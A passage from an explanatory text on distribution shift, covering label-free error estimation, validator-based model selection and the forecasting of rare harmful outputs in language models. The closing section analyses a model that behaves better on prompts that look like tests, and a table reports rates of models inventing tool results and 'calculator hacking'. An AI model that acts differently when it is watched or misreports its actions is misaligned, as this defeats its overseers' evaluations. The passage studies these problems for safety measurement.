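Domain-adversarial models can also help estimate another model's error. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) uses their predictions in place of the missing target labels. The method searches for a check model that disagrees as much as possible with the model under test on the target data, while keeping the check model's source error low and its features matched across source and target. The rate of disagreement is the estimate of target error.

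If C is the set of permitted check models, the estimate satisfies

| max_{c in C} d_Q(f, c) − R_Q(f) | ≤ max_{c in C} R_Q(c).

This holds because f and c disagree only where at least one is wrong, and f is wrong only where c is wrong or the two disagree. If every check model is wrong on at most 5% of target patients, the estimate is within five percentage points of the model's true error. For F, whose error is 20%, the estimate would be between 15% and 25%.

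Chuang and colleagues compared their method with an estimate based on the drop in confidence. For models trained only on the source data, their method had an average error of 7.3 points on digits and 3.4 on photographs of objects, compared with 40.6 and 10.6 for the confidence estimate. Both did better on domain-adversarial models, where the errors were 4.3 and 2.1 points for their method and 24.2 and 8.8 for the confidence estimate, so domain-adversarial training does not always make a model harder to assess. Rosenfeld and Garg later tested a much wider range of datasets and found that this training made confidence estimates less accurate.

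The method works only if the check models are good, and a developer needs target labels to be sure of that. Adding layers to the part of the network that produces the features raised the target error by as much as 19.8 points above the best setting. Checking one domain-adversarial model with another can also hide an error they share. In the example where 40% of target patients have the disease, suppose the model and every check model flag 10% of patients. Any two of them can disagree on at most 20%, so the estimated error cannot exceed 20%, although each model is wrong on at least 30%.

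Test-time adaptation more consistently improves estimates based on linear trends. It adjusts a trained model with unlabelled target data while the model is in use. One method, TENT, changes the network's normalization layers, which rescale its internal signals, to make its predictions more confident. This could make confidence a worse guide to accuracy, but agreement between models does not depend on confidence.

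In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023), Kim, Sun and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods on nine kinds of shift. On tissue images, where accuracy under shift had not been linearly related to accuracy on the original distribution, one of the methods, TENT, raised R² from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. On small photographs with added noise, TENT reduced the error of agreement-based accuracy estimates from 12.0 to 2.3 points.

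The likely reason comes from a simple model of the data by Miller and colleagues. Suppose each of two classes follows a normal distribution, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has a source accuracy of

Φ( θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ) ).

If the shift multiplies the means by α and the covariance by γ², the quantity in brackets is multiplied by α/γ for every classifier. On the probit scale, all classifiers therefore lie on one line through the origin with slope α/γ. If the shift also changes the direction of the means or the shape of the covariance, the quantity changes by different factors for different classifiers, and they no longer lie on one line.

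Kim and colleagues found that adaptation brought the networks' internal features close to this simple case. On the noisy photographs, the cosine similarity between the source and target means, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, rose from 0.69 to 0.99, and the similarity between the covariances rose from 0.75 to 0.97. The simple model gave a slope of 0.75 for the adapted networks, close to the measured 0.78. These results are not a full proof, because they do not explain why agreement follows the same line as accuracy.

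Making the features more alike can therefore help ALine, which needs the shift to affect different models in a regular way, but harm the critic, which needs enough difference between the two populations to reveal possible mistakes. The resulting estimates also apply only to the adapted models. A stronger line does not mean that adaptation has made the models better. On shifts where the line was already strong, it stayed strong whether adaptation raised or lowered target accuracy.

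## Choosing a model for new data without labels

Robustness training usually produces many models. A developer using domain-adversarial training has to choose λ, which sets how strongly to match the features, and decide when to stop training. Trying three values of λ and saving 50 checkpoints (versions of the model) from each run gives 150 candidates, and the developer may try other algorithms too. If the target hospital has no diagnoses for its own patients, the developer has to choose one model for it using a validator, a score that doesn't need target labels.

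### Ranking models and measuring their accuracy

The developer picks the candidate with the highest validator score, so only the order of the scores matters. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) defines the task as scoring models so that the scores rank them in the same order as their true accuracies. Suppose the candidates at the target hospital are F, G and a weaker model, H.

| Model | True accuracy | Estimate that is always 10 points too high | Estimate with small, uneven errors |
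|---|---|---|---|
| F | 80.0% | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| G | 83.2% | 93.2% | 81.2% |
| H | 75.0% | 85.0% | 75.0% |

The constant overestimate ranks the models correctly, so the developer chooses G. The uneven estimate has an average error of only 1.3 points, but it leads the developer to choose F because it rates F two points too high and G two points too low. That four-point difference is larger than G's true lead of 3.2 points. As with the new disease variant in the earlier example, an error that is the same for every model doesn't affect the choice, though it can make a model look good enough when it isn't.

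Researchers often grade validators by rank correlation, which can be high even when a validator gives its top score to a bad model. If a validator orders 99 of 100 models correctly but scores the worst one highest, the rank correlation is still 0.94, yet a developer who picks the top-scoring model gets the worst one. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) therefore uses a weighted correlation that emphasises models with high scores or high accuracies. In one test where the target images were artworks, a validator had an ordinary correlation of 0.85 but a weighted correlation of only 0.25.

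### DomainBed and the missing selection rule

The choice is hardest when the developer has no target data at all. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a testbed for methods that train on several domains and must work on an unseen one. Its first release had nine algorithms, including empirical risk minimization (ERM), group DRO, invariant risk minimization (IRM) and domain-adversarial training, and seven image datasets. For each algorithm and test domain, the researchers tried 20 random settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all, and compared three selection rules:

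- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. It assumes that the test domain is similar to them.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with each domain held out in turn, picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains, and retrains on all of them. It assumes that the training and test domains come from a common population of domains.
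- Oracle selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test domain. No developer without target labels could do this, so it serves only as a reference.

| Selection rule | ERM, average of seven datasets | Best algorithm's average | ERM on coloured digits | IRM on coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
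| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule, but changing the rule changed ERM's average by up to five points. Much of that change came from the coloured digits. Without them, ERM's averages are 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%.

IRM's result on the digits shows how much can depend on model selection. IRM beat ERM by nearly 12 points with oracle selection but had no advantage with training-domain validation. Models that use colour are more accurate on the training domains, so this validation favours them even though IRM is meant to prevent models from using colour. A developer using that rule would have missed the better model that IRM could produce.

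Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a training method is incomplete without a selection rule. Choosing the settings is itself a learning problem, which they consider at least as hard as fitting the model, since any of a model's parameters could be treated as a setting. Like all learning, it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Each algorithm makes its own assumption, so its designers should specify a selection rule that matches it. Otherwise users may choose a rule that contradicts the method, such as one that favours models relying on colour when IRM is being used to avoid that reliance.

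Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that a new training idea can be worth publishing before anyone knows how to tune it. They allow oracle results for such work, provided researchers label them clearly and limit access to the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that information can still leak, because researchers could use test results to decide which settings to search. It recommends testing each trained model on several unseen domains, because settings tuned to one are less likely to suit the others. With three test domains instead of one, the advantage from oracle selection shrank by 35% to 79%.

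DomainBed's results are from 2020, and some of its datasets may be unable to show any benefit from robustness. But its argument about model selection does not depend on which algorithm performed best.

### What validators measure

Unlabelled target records allow other kinds of validator, some of which start from labelled source cases. One is deep embedded validation (DEV), which You, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. DEV scores a model by its importance-weighted loss on source data, with weights based on the model's features and a correction that reduces the variance. The score is designed to be an unbiased estimate of target risk, so DEV uses performance estimation to select models.

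Other validators use only the model's outputs or features on target data. The entropy validator prefers confident models, so its favourite could be a model that confidently gives everyone the same diagnosis. Information maximization (InfoMax) tries to prevent this with the score

H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction),

where H is entropy, which is high for evenly spread probabilities and zero for complete certainty. A model that is certain everyone is healthy scores zero. With two labels, the highest score goes to a model that is always certain and gives each label half the time, which is a poor guide if only 11% of patients have the disease. ClassAMI instead groups the cases by their features and checks whether the groups match the model's labels.

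Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 35 code repositories published with papers on adaptation. In 30 of them, the code selected models with full access to target labels. The papers therefore reported accuracies for models that a user without labels might never find.

The researchers reran the algorithms under equal conditions, first with oracle selection. On Office-31, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects, the best algorithm beat domain-adversarial training by at most 5.6 points on any task. Papers from 2021 had reported leads that averaged as much as 15.7 points on a single task.

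Selection without labels made a larger difference. On all six Office-31 tasks, the model with the best DEV score was 3.2% accurate, the same as guessing at random among 31 categories. DEV scores can become extremely large or small when the weights hardly vary, and choosing the best score selects for those extremes. Discarding models with low source accuracy helped a lot, but across 11 tasks the models chosen with DEV were still about 15 points less accurate on average than the best available. An estimate that is unbiased for each model can therefore be a bad way to choose among many models.

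Musgrave and colleagues followed this in 2022 by testing 35 validator variants on a million checkpoints from ten algorithms across 31 tasks. For each algorithm, they looked for the validator whose scores best matched accuracy. Even with that validator, average accuracy was 1.7 to 6.3 points below that of oracle selection. These gaps are smaller partly because each validator chose only among models from one algorithm, and the researchers had used target labels to pick that validator.

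For domain-adversarial training, that validator was plain source accuracy. On a large set of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, it almost always ranked the original, unadapted model first, even though oracle selection showed that the adapted models could be 1 to 11 points more accurate, depending on the task.

*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) tested 15 validators on 21 shifts. The correlations between validator scores and accuracy ranged from −0.60 to 0.65. The best validator, V-measure, compares a model's predicted labels with groups in its features. Accuracy was 63.5% without adaptation and 72.4% when models were chosen using the true labels (oracle selection). Paired with a suitable algorithm, V-measure achieved about 70% of that improvement. The paper recommends computing validator scores on target records that were not used for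 adaptation, because a model can overfit even to unlabelled data. All the best validators worked better this way, though it leaves fewer records for adaptation.

Validators also failed to detect when adaptation had made a model worse. In one experiment, the SHOT algorithm adapted a model to each small batch of incoming images, which included artworks and clip art as well as photographs. The validators could have selected the original model, which had 57% accuracy, but the models selected by even the best validator averaged 36%.

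### A study of the whole process on medical images

In August 2026, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, examined training and selection together for medical diagnosis. They used nine datasets:

- four of brain scans, to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing
- four of chest X-rays, to detect pneumonia
- one with two types of retinal scan, SLO and OCT, to detect glaucoma

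They used these to build 11 scenarios, each with a labelled source and an unlabelled target, such as a different group of patients or a different type of scan. They trained ten adaptation algorithms, saved up to 150 checkpoints for each algorithm in each scenario, and scored them with 13 validators. Repeated runs brought the total to more than 80,000 checkpoints. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sick patients and the share of healthy patients that a model labels correctly. A model that gives everyone the same diagnosis therefore scores 50%.

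The algorithms usually produced a good adapted model. When the researchers used target labels to pick the best checkpoint from all the algorithms, it averaged 84.5% accuracy and beat the best unadapted model in every scenario. Models trained directly on labelled target data averaged 87.5%, but the best adapted model beat them in four scenarios. On the retinal scans, however, the best adapted models reached only 66% and 67%, so better selection alone would not make them useful.

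The main difficulty was finding the best model without labels. Selecting models with the best validator in each scenario gave an average accuracy of 78.2%, about 6.4 points below the best available model, and the gap reached 10.6 points in one scenario. The gap would be larger in practice, because the researchers needed target labels to identify the best validator. They also tried three other types of network in the scenario with the largest gap, and gaps of 6.1 to 8.3 points remained.

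On one pair of brain-scan datasets, ADNI-1 and ADNI-2, accuracy varied widely with the validator used to choose the model. The best adapted model was 93.2% accurate. Choosing with a version of DEV gave a model with 85.7% accuracy, and choosing with InfoMax gave one with 83.2%. The entropy validator gave one with exactly 50%, which is no better than giving every patient the same diagnosis.

Xiong and colleagues found no validator reliable enough for a developer to always use. On the same retinal scans, a validator based on the variety and confidence of a model's predictions had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.88 for one algorithm's checkpoints and −0.42 for another's. For a single algorithm, the validator ClassAMI had a correlation of 0.53 on a pair of brain-scan datasets and −0.51 on retinal scans. A developer who relied on either validator where its correlation was negative would tend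 to choose worse models, even though it had helped elsewhere.

Comparing checkpoints from different algorithms was harder still. On ADNI-1 and ADNI-2, source loss had a correlation of 0.57 with accuracy among one algorithm's checkpoints, but −0.04 across algorithms. The cross-algorithm test included only the ten best-scoring checkpoints from each algorithm, which are the ones a developer has to choose between. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, because correlations tend to be weaker among models with similar scores.

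The researchers tried two remedies. The first is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of the checkpoints that all the validators choose from all the algorithms, so nobody has to pick a single validator. The second is to label a few target cases and choose the checkpoint that does best on them. The table shows four of the 11 scenarios at the largest labelling budget tested, which was 25 brain scans or 5% of the cases in other datasets.

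| Source and target | Best validator, known only in hindsight | Ensemble | Small labelling budget | Best available model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, ADNI-1 to ADNI-2 | 85.7% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 93.2% |
| Chest X-rays, RSNA to a children's dataset | 79.1% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| Chest X-rays, CRD to LDD | 74.9% | 55.1% | 80.5% | 82.9% |
| Retinal scans, OCT to SLO | 62.7% | 66.3% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
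| Average of all 11 | 78.2% | 78.0% | 79.5% | 84.5% |

The ensemble beat the best validator in eight scenarios, but its accuracy fell to 55.1% in one where many of the chosen checkpoints were poor. Without labels, a hospital could not directly detect this drop. The ensemble also has to run many models on every image.

*Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, July 2026) uses a similar average to select one model. The developer uses each validator to choose a checkpoint from each algorithm, averages the chosen models' predictions to give every target image a provisional label, and picks the checkpoint that agrees best with those labels. Over seven scenarios, the selected models averaged 84.5% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the best single validator and 90.8% for the best available model. However, if most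 of the models in the average make the same mistake, this method will favour a model that makes it too.

Label-free ranking can work well when there are few candidates. In one set of tests, *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six pretrained models with a rank correlation of 0.943 in every scenario. With six models, this means that two adjacent models were swapped, and here they were in the middle of the ranking and had similar accuracies. By contrast, Xiong and colleagues ranked over a thousand checkpoints per scenario, many nearly identical. Their study covers only diagnoses with two possible answers, and they expect selection to be no easier in more complex tasks.

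### What a few target labels buy

In the August study, choosing models with the smallest labeled sample, five brain scans or 1% of the other datasets, gave an average accuracy of 74.8%, lower than with the best validator. Five scans allow only six possible scores, so many candidates tie. Even with 25 scans, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of eight points, more than the typical gap between the chosen and best models. The 5% sample was more useful on chest X-rays, where it can contain hundreds of images.

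Choosing which cases to label can reduce the number of labels needed to find a good model. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CODA, which first treats the candidates' combined prediction as a provisional answer for each case. From this it estimates how often each model confuses one category with another, and the probability that each model is the best. It then asks an expert to label the case expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is best, updates the probabilities and repeats. On more than half of 26 tasks, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels, and on more than 80% it needed fewer than 100.

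The best examples to label for choosing a model differ from the best ones for measuring its accuracy. Suppose F and G give different diagnoses for 100 of 1,000 target patients, and there are two possible diagnoses. G is right on 66 of the 100 and F on 34, which accounts for G's whole lead of 3.2 points. Labelling those 100 patients is enough to show that G is better. But G's accuracy is 66% on those patients and 83.2% on all 1,000. To estimate the overall figure, the hospital also needs labels for some patients on whom the models agree. Kay and colleagues likewise distinguish their task from active testing, which chooses labels to estimate one model's loss. Running active testing on every candidate and choosing the model with the best estimate needed far more labels than CODA.

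Musgrave and colleagues argued in 2021 that any available target labels should be used for training rather than for model selection. This is reasonable with thousands of labels, and the hospital may not need adaptation at all. With only 25, selection may be the better use, because they can help identify a good existing model, but training a large network on them is unlikely to improve it much. If the hospital trains on its labels, it also can't use them to test the resulting model fairly.

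### Why the winner's score is too high

The chosen model's validator score tends to overstate its accuracy, even if the validator estimates accuracy without bias for any model fixed in advance. Write the score of model i as

V_i = A_i + e_i,

where A_i is its true accuracy and e_i is an error that averages zero. A model can come first because A_i is high or because e_i is, so the winner's error is positive on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, give choosing the best-performing machine-learning model as an example.

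The earlier example of ten models compared on 100 hard patients showed the same effect, which grows with the number of candidates. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of three points. The highest score will average about 89.7%. Choosing the top-scoring model does no harm, since all the models are equally good, but a hospital that believed its score would expect about half as many mistakes as the model actually makes. The effect is smaller among checkpoints from the same training run because they make similar errors.

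The size of the bias also depends on how close the top options are. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that the bias in randomized experiments was largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties. When one option was clearly ahead, the bias was already small, and correcting for it often made the estimate worse. Checkpoints saved a few steps apart are likely to be nearly tied.

Validators also overrate some models more than others. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that when options have different biases, the winner is selected partly for its bias. For example, if a validator gives confident models higher scores, the winner is more likely to be overconfident. Scoring the winner again on fresh unlabelled patients would remove the error due to chance, but the validator would still overrate the model for its overconfidence. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven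 Decisions* (2026) proves a similar result for choosing medical treatments. If the model used to predict outcomes has the wrong form, the chosen treatment can look nearly as good as the best one but have no benefit, even when researchers use separate data to choose it and to evaluate it.

Zrnic and Fithian offer a correction that gives valid confidence intervals for the selected model's performance, however the candidates' errors are related. The correction suits models compared on labelled cases, but it can't measure how much a validator overestimates a model's performance under a particular shift. Measuring that requires labelled data from target patients who weren't used in the selection.

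The same bias affects the oracle figures in the medical-imaging study. The researchers used target labels to pick the best checkpoint, then reported its accuracy on the same cases. They had only about 100 brain-scan cases and more than a thousand checkpoints to choose from, so the best checkpoint's 93.2% accuracy was probably partly due to luck, and so may be part of its lead over the validators' choices. Luck should have less effect on the chest X-ray results because those datasets are much larger, and the study's widest gap, 10.6 points, was on one of them.

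## Language models: training behaviour and predicting it in use

A language model writes a response to a prompt, which is the text a user gives it. Before release, its developer tests it on prompts sampled from the source distribution. The prompts that users will send come from the target distribution Q. If the loss is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, then R_Q(f) is the rate of harmful responses in use. Developers want this rate to be low, and they also want to know what it is. Measuring it is difficult because a harmful response can be too rare to appear in a test and still occur thousands of times once millions of people use the model.

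### Training on failures

In adversarial training, the developer searches for prompts that make the model respond harmfully, trains it to respond well to them, and then searches the new model for remaining failures. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a version in which another model does the searching. The training aimed to make GPT-6 Astra ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content, and the success rate on tests of this rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

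Suppose a search finds 500 prompts that cause failures, and training fixes them all. The failure rate in use has probably fallen, but how far depends on how often users send prompts like those 500. They could account for nearly all the failures in use or almost none. The developer can't learn which from the search, because it looks for failures wherever they are easiest to find. The share of search attempts that find a failure is not an estimate of the failure rate in use either. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average traffic.

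A developer also can't test the new model on the 500 prompts it was trained on, just as a hospital can't test a model on its training patients. New prompts from the same search are better, but they may miss the same failures. According to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others. In some of its tests of resistance to misuse, OpenAI therefore took half the prompts from an attacker model that had not supplied any training data. Such tests show whether the protection extends to new attacks, but they don't measure how often the model will fail in use.

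### What 10,000 clean prompts show

Suppose the developer now draws 10,000 fresh prompts at random from real use and finds no harmful responses. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.03%.

Over 100 million uses, a rate of 0.03% means about 30,000 harmful responses. The real number may be far lower, but this test cannot rule out 30,000. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean prompts. The developer would need about 300 million clean prompts to lower the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses.

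The limit also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real use consists of long coding sessions, which the test leaves out, and the model does something harmful in 10% of them. That is 0.1% of all uses, or 100,000 failures in 100 million uses. Testing more prompts of the other kinds would lower the calculated limit without revealing any of these failures.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

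Wu and Hilton looked for ways to estimate very small probabilities without billions of samples. They estimated the probability that a small language model, with one, two or four layers, would output a particular token (a word or part of a word) next. They used eight artificial input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of computer code, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, usually too few for random sampling to produce the token even once.

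One approach is importance sampling, which also underlies the weighted accuracy estimates for classifiers. Here the researcher deliberately samples inputs that are likely to produce the token, then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the original probability of input x, q(x) is its probability in the new sample, and t is the token, then

Pr_p[ f(x) = t ] = E_q[ (p(x)/q(x)) × 1{f(x) = t} ],

where 1{f(x) = t} is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. Suppose one input in a million produces the token, and the new distribution makes all such inputs 10,000 times as common. Among 10,000 samples, about 100 will produce it. Each counts for only 1/10,000, so the estimate is (100/10,000)/10,000, or one in a million.

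Wu and Hilton built the new distribution in two ways. One raises the probability of tokens that favour the output, treating each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. Both need to find inputs that produce the output. If two kinds of input produce it and the search finds only one, the estimate will usually be too low.

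Activation extrapolation can estimate how often a model would output a particular token without finding an input that produces it. Just before the model outputs a token, its internal state is a list of numbers, called activations, that determine the score of every possible token. The main version of the method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records these activations for n random inputs and splits each list into two parts that add up to the original and are uncorrelated across inputs. It then adds every first part to every second part. The estimate is the share of these n² combinations that would produce the token.

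Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusually high, and each part is unusually high in one of every 1,000 inputs. A sample of 10,000 inputs will have about ten with a high first part and ten with a high second part, but probably none with both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million pairs, about 100 of which have both parts high, so the estimated probability is one in a million. This estimate is right if the parts are independent. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and if their high values tend to occur together, the true probability is higher.

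In the experiments, both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD. QLD beat a simpler extrapolation based on a normal curve, which was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Treating positions separately worked better on the smaller models, while the random walk worked better on the larger ones. But many raw estimates were zero, which the scoring rule could not handle. Wu and Hilton therefore first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

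Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduced a scoring rule that accepts estimates of zero. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate. Their method breaks a rare event into more common steps. If one case in ten reaches a first threshold, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, six steps give a probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method was more accurate than the best earlier one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD could score better because it usually overestimated.

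Developers could also use these estimates as a training objective, adjusting the model to lower the estimated probability. Wu and Hilton point out that with importance sampling this is essentially adversarial training, because it involves finding inputs that cause the output and training on them. Activation extrapolation could allow training against an output that nobody has managed to produce. Wu and Hilton's extreme example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random.

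After such training, a low estimate is weaker evidence that the output is rare. Training may have made the output rarer, or it may have made the two parts of the activations depend on each other in a way that QLD misses. The developer would need a different method to tell which happened.

Real harmful responses are also much longer than one token. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in whole responses, such as extreme length, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. The paper describes the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

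### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts in a small sample

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless response once may get a harmful one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability of a harmful response to a given prompt its elicitation probability. If that probability is one in 1,000, a test that samples one response will almost always get a harmless one. Measuring the probability itself reveals the risk before a harmful response appears.

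The method uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment. Let Q_p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the score of the one-in-n prompt rises linearly with log n once n is large. This line is fitted to the ten highest test scores and extended to larger n.

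This simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A straight line in ψ means the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast for the riskiest prompt is therefore 10^(−2.25) (about 0.6%) among 10,000 prompts and 10^(−1.69) (about 2%) among 100,000.

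In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts for a substance to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful response among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a method that fitted a curve to all the sampled prompts instead of only the riskiest. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the other method, and a low forecast gives false reassurance.

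In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were right in three-quarters of cases about whether any prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

Total risk depends on all the prompts, not only the riskiest one. If each of 100,000 prompts has only a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is still 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

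Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate them with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They also showed that checking one response per request can miss harmful behaviour. One open model's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response when they sampled 10,000 responses to each. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a test with one wording of each request may miss the riskiest version.

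Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and study only the increase in the number of prompts. The forecast could fail if users adapted their prompts to the model or began using it for new tasks. It also applies only to the model tested, so a developer who trains on the ten riskiest prompts needs a new forecast from a fresh sample.

### Predicted and observed rates

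Developers who already run a popular model can test its successor on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They took recent conversations with the current model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers graded its real conversations in the same way.

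The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Observed in the previous model | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
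| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in invented tool results almost exactly. Its worst error was a factor of 21, on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes in rate that were at least 1.5-fold. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's difficult test prompts also cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts.

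Predicting that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as its predecessor worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate on only 11 of the 20 behaviours, although it was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues also revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the observed rates.

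To find the source of the errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The simulated rates still differed from the observed ones, which suggested that the simulation differed from the real system, for example in how the model's tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in users' conversations from one model to the next were therefore a smaller source of error than the imperfect simulation of the real system.

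Outside researchers can't see private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

Even large simulations miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues calculated that their check of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations should reveal any new kind of misbehaviour with a rate above roughly 0.003%, if the audit notices everything that occurs at least ten times. At a rate just below that, there would still be nearly 2,900 failures in 100 million uses. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

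OpenAI has since published forecasts with its new models, but they have been hard to check. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation in the meantime. It does report one comparison of forecast and outcome, for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release. A simulation of coding work by OpenAI staff predicted that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size, although the absolute rates remained low.

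### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 0.1% of all prompts. Suppose also that 99% of test prompts look like tests, but only 5% of real prompts do. The developer trains the model on its test failures, and it learns to avoid harmful responses only when a prompt looks like a test. Its failure rate on tests falls to 1% × 0.1% = 0.001%, but its failure rate in use falls only to 95% × 0.1% = 0.095%.

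Fresh test prompts would not reveal the problem if they also looked like tests. The model would have about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 of them without a failure, and the developer would then calculate an upper limit of 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The expected number is 95,000. Weighting the test prompts to match real use could correct the estimate, but the developer would need to know which prompts look like tests to the model.

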